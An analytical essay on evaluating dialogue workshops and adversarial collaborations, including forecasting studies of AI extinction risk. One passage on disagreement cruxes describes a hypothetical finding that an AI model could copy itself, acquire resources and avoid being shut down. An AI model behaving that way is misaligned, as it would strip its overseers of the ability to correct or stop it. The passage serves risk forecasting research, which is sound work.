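All the programmes so far treated meeting the adversary as essential. Goldenberg, Cohen-Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the impact and durability of a group malleability intervention*, tested workshops without such a meeting. They randomly assigned 508 Israelis in three locations to one of three five-hour workshops, all presented as leadership training. One taught that groups of people can change and improve, an idea psychologists call group malleability. Another taught participants to take other people's perspectives, an established technique for improving relations between groups. The third taught coping skills and served as a neutral comparison.

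Over the next six months, when violence was frequent, people taught about malleability had better attitudes towards the other side than people taught to cope. They were also more hopeful and more willing to make concessions. Teaching malleability worked at least as well as teaching perspective-taking, and better in some respects.

This trial's great strength is that everyone in it attended something. The coping group also spent five hours with other people listening to a trainer, so those things cannot explain why the malleability group did better. The violence alone cannot explain it either, because all three groups lived through the same six months. The trial also measured willingness to make concessions, which is closer to a political position than empathy or trust is. However, a citizen who accepts a concession on a questionnaire risks much less than an adviser who recommends it to a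 minister.

The trial offers no direct support for bringing enemies together, since it tested lessons for Israelis rather than meetings with Palestinians. If anything, it is slightly awkward for organisers of such meetings, because five hours of teaching produced a lasting difference at a small fraction of the cost of a four-day retreat for two delegations. Nobody compared the two directly, so we cannot say which works better. Experts also have a reason to meet that these participants did not. They need to learn what the other side would accept, and only the other side can tell them that, though a lesson may persuade them that their enemies are capable of change.

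A programme can also combine teaching with a meeting between the two sides. In *Making Intergroup Contact More Fruitful*, Goldenberg, Endevelt and colleagues studied 141 Jewish-Israeli and Palestinian adolescents. They varied only the preparation for the meeting, and they report that encouraging the belief that groups can change improved cooperation. The meeting itself cannot account for the difference, since all the adolescents took part in it.

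### The facilitator inside the package

These studies suggest that workshops leave some participants with warmer attitudes than they would otherwise have had, and that the difference can last six months or a year while the conflict continues. The evidence comes from a few studies with different weaknesses. The best evidence that attitudes stay warmer after the two sides meet comes from Sri Lanka, but participants there may have differed from non-participants from the start. The best randomised evidence of a lasting change comes from workshops that taught only one side. Randomised programmes that brought the sides together had mixed results, and in Ethiopia attitudes improved but behaviour did not.

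These studies do not isolate the facilitator's contribution. The Sri Lankan participants received four days together, a schedule of activities, new acquaintances and the organisers' attention. The control groups received none of these, so the comparison can only measure the effect of the programme as a whole. The sports league had coaches who encouraged good relations, but supervising a ball game is different from what Kelman did, and the researchers did not compare teams with and without a coach.

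An experiment in Mozambique clearly illustrates the problem because its meetings closely resembled facilitated dialogue. The experiment, reported in *The power of dialogue*, involved people displaced by an Islamist insurgency and residents of the places they had fled to. Researchers randomly assigned participants to half-day meetings of eight to ten people, and a local leader moderated each meeting according to a set protocol. Two or three days later, the meetings had improved relations between the displaced people and their hosts.

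The researchers used games and list experiments as well as ordinary surveys. In a list experiment, respondents say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones, so they can admit to an unpopular view without anyone knowing. This is a good way to address the concern that participants are only being polite. But attendees had both a meeting and a moderator, while non-attendees had neither, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the moderator from that of the meeting. The local leader may have been essential, or ten neighbours with an afternoon and a list of questions might have done just as well without one.

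Rouhana wants practitioners to describe each element of what he calls the "package" well enough for others to reproduce the whole. This is hard because teams that share a design can still run it differently. D'Estree and Babbitt, for example, worked within Kelman's framework but put more weight than he did on personal experience, emotion and self-disclosure. Others have mixed problem solving with lectures and practice negotiations. A good result for one of these workshops doesn't automatically apply to the others, and an average across all of them would not match how any facilitator actually works.

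Measuring the facilitator's effect separately would require a third group. It would consist of similar people meeting for the same number of days with the same agenda, but with a co-chair from each side instead of an outside facilitator. In the invented workshop example, scores rose by 0.6 among participants and by 0.3 among people who stayed home. If the third group's scores rose by 0.5, the meeting itself would account for 0.2 of the improvement and the outside facilitator for 0.1.

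The study would be hard to run because detecting an effect a third as large requires about nine times as many people, other things being equal. It would also need several facilitators. If the same person ran every session, the extra 0.1 might reflect that person's talent rather than what outside facilitators usually add.

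## Experts' forecasts before and after structured disagreement

Most participants in these comparisons were students or children, and the surveys mainly recorded how they felt about the other side. Forecasting researchers have worked with experts and measured their beliefs about facts. Each expert estimates the probability of a precisely defined event, such as human extinction by 2100, argues with people who disagree, and then estimates it again. The researchers can then see how much each forecast changed and in which direction, and whether the gap between the two camps narrowed.

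Forecasting in numbers also reveals disagreements that are easy to miss in words. Two delegations could sign a statement calling a risk "serious" without noticing that one meant 2% and the other 40%.

### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a research organisation in the United States, ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's summary, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 89 experts in fields relevant to global catastrophes and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. Between June and October they went through four stages of deliberation, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved others' forecasts.

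The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts remained far apart. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, found it puzzling that people with an incentive to persuade each other had not converged after months of debate and millions of words. It is also puzzling in theory, because Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people with the same prior beliefs cannot "agree to disagree" once their current estimates are common knowledge between them. If they still disagree, they must have started from different assumptions, or at least one of them doubts, or should doubt, the other's reasoning.

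In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that the groups stayed apart because many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had too little time to absorb them in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. If he was right, more time and better moderation should have brought the groups closer together.

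### Eight weeks with moderators

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. It recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The researchers found many of this group through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

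Over eight weeks, participants argued on an online forum and held a one-to-one video call every fortnight with someone from the other camp. The moderators started forum threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when the tone became combative. They also ran about 35 of the hour-long calls, asking each participant to summarise the other's view and steering the pair towards questions that might change their minds.

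The sceptics were exposed to more of the other side's case. They read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

All 22 gave a probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover:

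| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The amount by which the groups converged depends on the scale used. The gap between their medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, or by about a fifth. On a logarithmic scale of odds, where doubling the odds counts equally whether they start out tiny or large, it shrank by only about 8%. It is also unclear whether the sceptics moved towards the other side, since their median rose but their mean fell. Five of them raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another raised a forecast only to correct a typing error.

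Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but their reasons point less to persuasion than the shift alone would suggest. Three said they had become more optimistic about the political response, including one who went from 60% to 30%. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and governments and the public had begun to take notice. Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared, one had shifted some probability to a future in which AI takes over without causing such a catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

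The discussion itself may therefore have changed people's forecasts even less than the medians changed. The project had no comparison group to measure how much the news alone was shifting opinion, though well over a hundred other forecasters from the tournament could have served as one.

### What still divided them

Rosenberg and colleagues also wanted to know why the two groups disagreed. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change someone's estimate of the long-term risk. For the 33 most promising, each participant estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was.

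This is enough to work out what they would think if the answer was no. If U is the catastrophe and C is a "yes" to the crux, a consistent forecaster's current estimate has to satisfy

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C).

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A concerned participant with the alias Riley gave this a 55% chance. Riley put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, and would raise it to 35% if testers found such a model and lower it to about 24% if they didn't. A sceptic called Flint gave the finding a 1% chance, and would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe only from 1.1% to 1.3% if it happened.

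The gap between Riley and Flint would narrow from 29 points to about 23 if the finding never came, and widen to 34 if it did. The researchers calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, the answer to this question would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

Giving a low probability also makes people seem less open-minded than they are. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later putting it above 1%, however open-minded they are. People also may not know what would change their minds. The concerned participants generally did not expect new AI policies to affect their estimates much, but the main reason they gave for changing their estimates was political attention to AI.

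The two groups' forecasts for the more distant future differed mainly in timing. Both thought it likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They also gave fairly similar chances (30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group) that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being. But the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

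This stemmed from a disagreement about evidence. The concerned participants were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, and thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI. The sceptics distrusted long chains of reasoning and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly.

Each group also trusted its own experts. The sceptics' most informative crux was whether superforecasters would become more worried. If prominent researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) became much less worried, the concerned group expected to become less worried too, but the median sceptic expected no change. These are only predictions about hypothetical news, but they give some support to Kelman's practice of inviting people with influence on their own side, since people may treat a colleague's change of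 mind as evidence even when they would dismiss an opponent's.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and the answers matched well. Concerned participants correctly reported, for example, that the sceptics thought killing every human would be very difficult. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them. The researchers also ran no matching survey at the start, so the results cannot show that the moderated discussions improved anyone's understanding.

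### A refereed test of two theories

The participants in the AI project had few new facts to argue about. Scientists in an adversarial collaboration can run an experiment, which lets the two sides agree in advance which results would count against each of them.

In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested two prominent theories of how the brain produces conscious experience against each other. Proponents of integrated information theory define consciousness as a network's capacity to influence itself, and locate it mainly towards the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, consciousness arises when the brain broadcasts information widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, plays a central part.

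Proponents of both theories and a consortium of neutral researchers designed the experiments together. Before seeing the results, they registered the predictions, the criteria for passing or failing, and how they would interpret each outcome. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), who included leading proponents of both theories, published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*. The neutral teams then collected and analysed the data without the proponents. They showed faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes to 256 people and recorded their brain activity in three ways.

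Both theories failed important tests. Workspace theorists predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it disappeared. In the main analysis, none of the 655 electrodes there recorded both bursts as predicted, although the same method found the pattern elsewhere in the brain. Integrated information theorists predicted lasting synchronised activity between areas at the back of the brain, but the researchers didn't find it. This second failure is easier to dispute because few electrodes covered one of the relevant areas.

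In the article, the neutral researchers set out the problems for each theory, and proponents of each theory gave their own interpretations in separate sections. The consortium named no winner and left readers to judge. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later commentary, notes that the workspace theory's proponents have also published their own interpretation of the data. Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen that both camps could save their theories by revising the claim about where in the brain consciousness arises and keeping the mathematical or computational core.

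Stanislas Dehaene, a leading workspace theorist, and Giulio Tononi, who originated integrated information theory, are both authors of the article that lists the failed predictions, so the proponents did not simply ignore them. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests in monkeys and mice that Tononi and proponents of the rival theory have since planned. The collaboration produced a public record of failed predictions that both camps had agreed to count, although the article does not report anyone switching theories.

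Even when both sides agree on a test, it may put one theory at greater risk than the other. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from another collaboration on consciousness, points out that an experiment may test one theory's central claim but only a peripheral claim of its rival. If the rival's prediction fails, its supporters can still keep most of their theory.

Experts seem rarely to switch sides in adversarial collaborations in general. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers, often saying that they now better understood when each side was right. Nobody said that the results favoured the opponent, and five thought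 their opponents had not changed enough. The scholars were recalling projects that were finished or nearly finished, so their answers probably make such projects seem to go better than they do.

### Should experts converge?

Convergence is an improvement only if it makes people more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute later scored 38 of the tournament's questions that had been settled by mid-2025, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge for language models, the experts had given a 25% chance to the result that occurred and the superforecasters 7.2%. If the two groups had met halfway, at about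 16%, they would have agreed, but the experts' forecast would have been worse.

The same goes for a question about when an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had predicted 2030 and superforecasters 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. These results don't show that the experts were right about extinction, since predicting a test score two years ahead may require quite different skills from predicting events through the end of the century. But they do mean that the 2022 and 2023 forecasts are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

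The lack of convergence is a failure only if the organisers needed participants to agree on the probability, and they may not have. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response, because both were far too high. Two governments whose advisers thought this way could cooperate on safety while still disagreeing about the probability. An organiser who wants a common policy might do better to ask about policies directly.

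An accurate account of a disagreement can be useful even if it persuades nobody. Both sides can learn from it that they already agree powerful AI is coming, and that they should instead discuss how soon it could escape human control. But organisers also tend to claim that the two sides understand each other better when a meeting has changed nothing, so the claim is credible only if understanding is measured at the start and the end, as the forecasts were.

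By that standard, the AI project did little to persuade participants, but it produced a useful, if incomplete, account of their disagreement. The researchers identified what the groups disagreed about, but said they did not know why some people trust theoretical arguments and others trust past rates of change.

### Moderators, referees and delegations

None of these projects isolates the effect of a facilitator. A few calls in the AI project had no moderator, but all the participants also spent weeks on a moderated forum. The closest comparison is between the two AI exercises. The second had more intensive moderation and a single topic, yet its participants hardly converged. This suggests that a lack of moderation was not the reason the tournament's forecasters failed to converge, but the evidence is weak, partly because the institute chose the later participants for how strongly they disagreed.

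The neutral scientists in the consciousness project collected the evidence and reported which predictions had failed, whereas Kelman's facilitators took no position on anyone's claims. The scientists also got rivals to accept a common test, which is some evidence in favour of referees in disputes that an experiment can help to settle. But referees and facilitators do some of the same work. Arbiters told Isch and colleagues that they had paused heated meetings and moved opponents into separate email threads to negotiate.

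The experts in these studies also spoke only for themselves, so they risked little by changing a forecast from 25% to 20%. An adviser in an official or semi-official dialogue might be unwilling to state a number. Admitting to a 30% chance that his own country's safeguards will fail would give the other side intelligence, and they might reasonably doubt that he believed a figure of 2%. Collecting forecasts privately would reduce this problem, but he would still have to trust whoever collected them.

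## What participants say afterwards and what transcripts show

Organisers of real dialogues rarely collect forecasts. More often they ask participants, on the last afternoon or some months later, whether and how the meeting changed them. These self-reports are easy to collect, and they come from influential people whom researchers can rarely assign to workshops at random.

The first difficulty is that some people don't answer. In a hypothetical case, 24 people attend a workshop and receive a questionnaire a month later. Eighteen reply, and 15 of those say their views have changed. The organisers can truthfully report that 83% of respondents said their views had changed. But the share among all attendees would be 63% (15 of 24) if none of the six who didn't reply had changed their views, and 88% (21 of 24) if all six had.

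People may not have replied because they got little out of the meeting, which would make the lower figure more realistic, or because it has become dangerous to admit they went. Even if all 24 had replied, the organisers would only know how many people said they had changed.

### Why people misjudge their own change

Participants might give flattering answers for several reasons, the most obvious being politeness towards organisers who have paid for their flights, listened patiently for three days and may invite them again. Anonymity helps less than it would in a large survey, because with a dozen people on each side the organisers can often guess who wrote what.

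Rouhana warns that participants may also overestimate a workshop's impact to justify the effort they put into it, which can happen even when nobody else will read their answers. Psychologists explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two thoughts that clash. A participant who has given up a week and risked being called a traitor can ease that discomfort by raising his opinion of the workshop. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had some women students read obscene words aloud before they could join a discussion group. These women rated a dull recording of the group more highly than women who had faced a milder test or none.

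Memory is a third problem, because a participant who reports a change is comparing his present view with his memory of the old one, which may be wrong. In a 1984 study, Michael Conway and Michael Ross randomly assigned students to a study-skills course or a waiting list. The course did not improve grades, but afterwards the students who had taken it remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which could make them feel they had improved.

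Faulty memory can also hide a real change. In a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, school pupils discussed busing to integrate schools. Each group included a well-prepared pupil working for the researchers, who argued against the others' position. Many pupils changed their minds, then remembered their earlier opinions as closer to their new ones than they had been. If asked, they would probably have said the discussion had not changed them much.

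The results of the two experiments may differ because students expect a course to improve them, while people generally like to think their opinions are stable. Workshop participants could overstate or understate how much their views changed. They know the organisers hope for a change, but a politician with a reputation for consistency may prefer to think he held his current view all along. Rouhana adds that interviews can detect only changes a participant is aware of, and that people's views and even behaviour can change without their noticing.

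So self-reports don't give a reliable maximum or minimum for how much participants' thinking changed. Organisers can avoid the memory problem by asking about present views before and after the workshop and calculating the change themselves. They can reduce the effect of politeness by asking questions that a participant can get wrong, such as which of three proposals the other delegation would reject first, and why. A participant can claim to understand the other side better just to please his hosts, but wanting to please them won't help him answer these questions correctly.

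### Forty interviews about Belfast

Leonard Doob, a psychologist at Yale University, organised two early workshops. He and his colleagues borrowed from sensitivity training, in which people learn from how they treat one another in the room, whereas Kelman's participants mostly analysed the politics of their conflict.

Doob first tried facilitation in 1969, at a workshop with Ethiopians, Kenyans and Somalis, whose countries were in dispute over their borders. *The Fermeda workshop* (Doob, Foltz and Stevens, 1969) described the meeting that same year, while memories of it were fresh but before anyone could tell what the participants would make of it at home.

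The next workshop took place in Scotland in 1972, the deadliest year of the Northern Ireland conflict, and brought together 56 people from different Belfast communities. It combined the methods of the Tavistock Institute in London and the National Training Laboratories in the United States, which both ask group members to study their own group's behaviour.

Doob and Foltz (1974) describe the follow-up in *The Impact of a Workshop upon Grass-Roots Leaders in Belfast*. Nine months after the workshop, interviewers asked 40 of the 56 participants about changes they had noticed in themselves, organisations they had planned at the workshop, and how effective they had been since returning to Belfast. Everyone found the workshop impressive, and many said it had helped them personally. It had also helped some, but not all, to develop or carry out their own plans despite intimidation. Doob and Foltz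 call the results "not clear-cut".

The answers about plans are better evidence than the answers about personal growth, because other people in Belfast would know whether a youth club or a tenants' group existed nine months later. These answers about plans also describe what participants did at home, which is rare in this literature. But nobody knows how many of these energetic local leaders would have carried out their plans anyway.

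Boehringer, Bayley and colleagues (1974) gave a much harsher verdict in the same issue of the journal. *The destructive application of group techniques to a conflict* argued that the workshop's goals were ill-defined and contradictory, and that it had therefore failed on its own terms and harmed many of the participants. Doob, Foltz and five colleagues responded directly after the critique in *Rationale, Research, and Role Relations in the Stirling Workshop* (Alevy, Bunker and colleagues, 1974), which covers the thinking behind the workshop, the research on it and the roles people played.

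The goals of such a workshop could conflict. A local leader who learns to question his group's hostility may benefit personally but lose influence because his neighbours no longer trust him. Kelman and Cohen raised a similar concern, that conditions which help people to change may hinder them in influencing policy. The danger was greater in Belfast in 1972, when a leader suspected of softening towards the other side risked violence as well as the loss of his position.

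The interviews do not rule out the critics' charge. Even if all 40 people interviewed had said the workshop did them no harm, the 16 who weren't interviewed would still make up 29% of the group, which most people would call "many", and anyone the workshop had hurt had good reason to avoid an interview about it. The charge and the follow-up could also both be right, because a workshop can help some people and harm others, or move someone deeply and then leave him isolated at home.

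Boehringer and colleagues were based in Belfast, so they were better placed than professors at Yale to hear about trouble after the participants came home. But people who dislike a project will hear more of the bad stories about it, and its organisers will hear more of the good ones. More convincing evidence would have come from an interviewer with no stake in the workshop who asked everyone the same questions about harm and made a special effort to find the missing 16.

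Rouhana cites the dispute as a warning against the common assumption that any contact between adversaries is better than none. He also reports that some participants resent psychological interventions and see them as breaking the rules. He and his colleague Susan Korper proposed that organisers tell participants in advance what kind of discussion to expect, and treat this as part of their contract with them. This would not prevent all harm, but participants who had agreed to discuss politics would not be led into personal matters without warning.

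### Learning that did not last between meetings

In 1990 Kelman and Rouhana began a continuing workshop, in which the same high-ranking Israelis and Palestinians met repeatedly over several years. Kelman's earlier one-off workshops had aimed mainly to help each side understand the other's needs and constraints, but participants in the new series were supposed to develop ideas together and take them to leaders and the public.

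The meetings were confidential but not secret, and participants were responsible for getting political clearance and reporting back to policymakers. The Palestinians would attend only with the PLO's explicit approval and with a PLO member in their group. The Israelis who met that person included legislators, a former ambassador and a future minister, when Israel still refused to negotiate with the PLO.

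The facilitators could see what participants retained from one meeting to the next. Rouhana writes that at every meeting he saw signs that participants could not always apply earlier insights to new events, especially when relations between the two societies were going badly. He saw the same in a later Israeli–Palestinian working group that had met periodically for more than three years. He concludes that participants unlearn at least some of what they learn, and often have to relearn it when they meet again.

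His explanation is that the workshop lets participants hear how the other side sees events, which they can't do at home. When a bomb goes off or an army closes a road, they hear only their own side's interpretation, from newspapers, colleagues and family. People also tend to notice whatever fits their existing picture of an enemy, and want to think well of their own side.

Rouhana's report is more believable than most organisers' accounts because it is unflattering to workshops he helped to run. But it is an impression rather than a measurement, and "unlearning" could mean three different things. A participant may have forgotten what he was told, in which case a written summary might help. He may remember it but not see that it applies to the latest crisis, in which case a phone call from a counterpart might help. Or he may see that it applies but, after a week of funerals, not want to say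 so to people from the side he blames, in which case he may simply need time.

Unlearning also makes the last afternoon a poor time to measure lasting change. Suppose researchers score, from 0 to 10, how well participants can explain current events from the other side's point of view. The average is 4 before the first meeting, 7 at the end of it, and 5 when the second meeting begins. The questionnaire on the last day would show a gain of three points, but only one of those points would remain by the second meeting.

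Suppose the second meeting also ends at 7, and the third begins at 6. Someone looking only at the closing scores would think the dialogue had stopped working, but the opening scores show that participants are retaining more each time. Organisers of a series can collect opening scores easily, because the participants are coming back anyway. They should do so in private and before each meeting's first session, since an hour of discussion may be enough to restore what participants had lost. They should also record what has been in the news, so that they don't blame the workshop for a drop in scores caused by outside events.

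### Why organisers see more success than there is

Rouhana, a facilitator himself, thinks facilitators are likely to overestimate what they achieve, even though they see every session and know the participants. He thinks this is partly because they build careers and reputations on this work and have to justify the money and effort that went into it.

Rouhana is more worried about errors that honest people make without noticing. A workshop may be the facilitator's only activity connected with the conflict, while for most participants it is one of many. He suggests that facilitators can come to mistake the workshop for the conflict itself, and that this may be why many of them don't bother to learn its history or follow recent events. They judge progress by how participants get on in the room.

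The method encourages this. A facilitator who thinks a conflict persists because the two sides reason or relate to each other badly will see better reasoning and relations in the room as progress towards peace. But the sides may also be fighting over land or water, and the stronger one may see no need to compromise. Rouhana thinks this neglect of power and resources explains why some practitioners are comfortable intervening in conflicts they know little about.

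Facilitators may also overrate the importance of the people they invite. A workshop typically has four to eight participants from each side, out of thousands who influence opinion and could have come. A retired general who attends may be important, but the facilitator has listened to him for three days without hearing from the generals who disagree with him.

Louise Diamond's account of her workshops in Cyprus shows how confident practitioners can become. She wrote that probing the interests and needs behind people's positions "almost inevitably leads to what we call shift", meaning a change of heart and mind. Rouhana quotes this and objects that nobody should accept such a connection without testing it. Diamond may have seen such changes many times, but she saw them in people who had chosen to come, in a setting she had designed, and she would have had difficulty seeing whether the changes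 lasted.

Participants' praise can go just as far beyond the evidence. Demirdöğen (2011), in *A Social-Psychological Approach To Conflict Resolution*, writes that participants evaluated workshops as highly beneficial to the peace process. Participants are good judges of whether they enjoyed a meeting and fair judges of whether they learned from it. But whether it benefited a peace process depends on events elsewhere that they may not have witnessed, so claims of that benefit need evidence from other people.

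Rouhana doesn't measure how much organisers overestimate, and his reasons do not prove that any given organiser is wrong. They do suggest that someone else should do the evaluation. He did not fully follow this precaution himself, because when he wrote, he was studying whether participants in his and Kelman's workshops had passed on what they learned to decision makers or the public. He recognised that participants might be biased, and suggested using them to find other people to interview. For example, a minister's adviser who recalls hearing an idea from a participant is better evidence that the idea was passed on than the participant's own recollection.

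### Kelman's intermediate goals

Kelman thought it wrong to judge a workshop by whether peace followed, which is the obvious alternative if participants and facilitators are both unreliable judges. In a 1992 passage that Rouhana quotes, he describes the aim as an environment that makes the parties readier to enter negotiations, bring them to a satisfactory conclusion and transform their relationship afterwards. A workshop should therefore be judged on intermediate goals, which are more than a good discussion but less than a peace treaty.

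Demirdöğen describes how workshops might help at each stage of a negotiation. Before talks begin, they can help create an atmosphere in which the parties are willing to negotiate. During the talks, they can reframe an issue on which negotiators are stuck, and after an agreement they can help the two sides carry it out.

Kelman is right that peace is too demanding a test, since outside events can undo what even a good workshop achieves. Peace can also follow a workshop that did nothing to bring it about. Intermediate goals are closer to what a dozen people can influence, and researchers have a better chance of finding out whether the workshop contributed to them.

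The danger is that organisers choose the goal after seeing the result. If no talks take place, they can say that the workshop improved the atmosphere. If talks take place and fail, they can say that it clarified the issues, and if nobody takes up its ideas, that these may prove useful one day. Rouhana himself describes a "latency effect", in which a government dismisses an idea and returns to it years later, when the balance of power has changed. This may well happen, but if organisers can always appeal to it, no result would count as a failure. Rouhana also complains that some practitioners use the difficulty of measurement as an excuse for any intervention at all.

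Intermediate goals are fair if organisers commit to them in advance. They might predict, for example, that within a year at least three participants will publicly defend direct talks they had previously opposed or avoided discussing. If fewer than three do, the workshop has missed its goal, whatever happens to the peace process. Organisers also have to explain why reaching the goal would matter. Kelman credits his workshops with helping to prepare the Oslo accords, but improving the atmosphere is useful only if it makes someone more likely to negotiate.

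### Records of what people said

A transcript records what people said at the time, so it doesn't depend on their memory. It can also show what the facilitator did, which participants may barely have noticed. Rouhana gives the example of Jay Rothman, another practitioner, who described a method in which the third party leads participants through four stages: stating the conflict as adversaries, reflecting on it, inventing solutions that serve both sides, and setting an agenda. From the transcript excerpts that Rothman published, Rouhana concluded that the third party seemed to be training the participants as well as facilitating their discussion.

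Transcripts of real workshops are rare because Kelman's ground rules forbid minutes and a leaked recording could end a career. Researchers therefore have to ask permission to record, and the groups that agree may be those with the least to hide. People who know they are being taped may also speak for the record, which the ground rules try to prevent.

One way to use such records is to look for phases. In a 1995 article on joint thinking between adversaries, Rouhana described how the continuing workshop developed. He later explained that his model takes account of both the natural dynamics of a small group and the agenda that the third party sets. The third party steers the group through the phases by balancing the two. Saunders and his colleague Randa Slim also divided sustained dialogue into phases, but Rouhana thinks their account implies that a dialogue passes through them naturally.

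In Kelman's workshops, the facilitators ask participants to discuss needs first and solutions later. A transcript in which people explain their fears on the first day and work on proposals together on the last therefore doesn't show by itself that their thinking changed. They may simply have followed the schedule.

Joint thinking that the agenda did not call for would be better evidence. For example, an Israeli might interrupt a session about grievances to suggest how a Palestinian leader could win support at home for a compromise, or the group might return to a shared problem over dinner. A group moving on to joint thinking sooner at its fourth meeting than at its first would also be evidence, although familiarity with the procedure could contribute to that too.

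Researchers can also count particular kinds of remark, a method called coding. They divide a transcript into units, such as speaking turns, and write rules for classifying them. Two or more people then apply the rules separately, ideally without knowing which day a remark comes from. If the coders often disagree, the category is too vague to be useful.

Raw agreement between coders can be misleading, however. Suppose about one remark in ten acknowledges a concern of the other side. Two coders who each marked a tenth of the remarks at random would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), mostly because both had left the same remarks unmarked. Agreement of 85% on such a category is therefore only slightly above chance. Good studies report a figure that corrects for chance agreement.

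What counts as success also depends on the categories chosen. In a 1998 study of Israeli–Palestinian workshops, d'Estrée and Babbitt examined emotion and self-disclosure, which they valued more than Kelman did, and whether participants recognised what was happening in their relationship. Suppose a woman describes the night soldiers searched her parents' house, and a man from the other side says he once took part in such searches. Coders interested in disclosure would mark this as an important moment, while coders looking for joint political ideas might mark nothing. A more politically focused facilitator might also have moved the group on.

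Neither choice is wrong, but researchers can't infer that participants developed better policies from a rise in self-disclosure, or that they came to trust each other from a list of proposals. Researchers should also settle on categories before they read the transcripts, since three days of talk contain enough remarks to support almost any interpretation.

### Scoring complexity

Integrative complexity is a more general measure that scores statements, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. Coders look first for differentiation, which means recognising more than one side or aspect of an issue, and then for integration, which means explaining how those aspects relate. Philip Tetlock, one of the psychologists behind the survey of adversarial collaborations, applied the measure to British members of parliament and American senators in the 1980s.

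Consider two invented statements about a border crossing that one side keeps closing:

- "They close the crossing to humiliate us. Everything they say about security is a lie."
- "They close it because they fear attacks, and we see each closure as a punishment, which makes young men angrier and attacks more likely. A day's warning might break the circle."

The first statement would score 1, because it allows only one explanation. The second might score 5, because it describes how the closure looks from both sides and how each side's reaction feeds the other's. If the speaker had said only that one side fears attacks and the other feels punished, the statement would score about 3, since it would contain two perspectives but not connect them. Scores of 6 and 7 are for statements that combine several such connections into a broader account.

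The score measures how complex people's reasoning is, regardless of what they conclude. Someone could say that the other side's merchants want the crossing open and its generals want it shut, so a small concession to the merchants would set them against the generals and weaken both. That statement is hostile, but it is about as complex as the second statement. "We should stop killing each other" would score 1. A rise in complexity therefore doesn't prove that a speaker has goodwill or is right.

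Scores also depend on circumstances that have little to do with thinking. People say simpler things when they are angry, have only 30 seconds to speak, or are speaking a foreign language, and many workshops take place in English. If a facilitator sums up every exchange by explaining how the two sides' fears are connected, participants may begin to copy that way of talking. An evaluator should leave out the facilitator's own words and compare statements on the same topic and of similar length.

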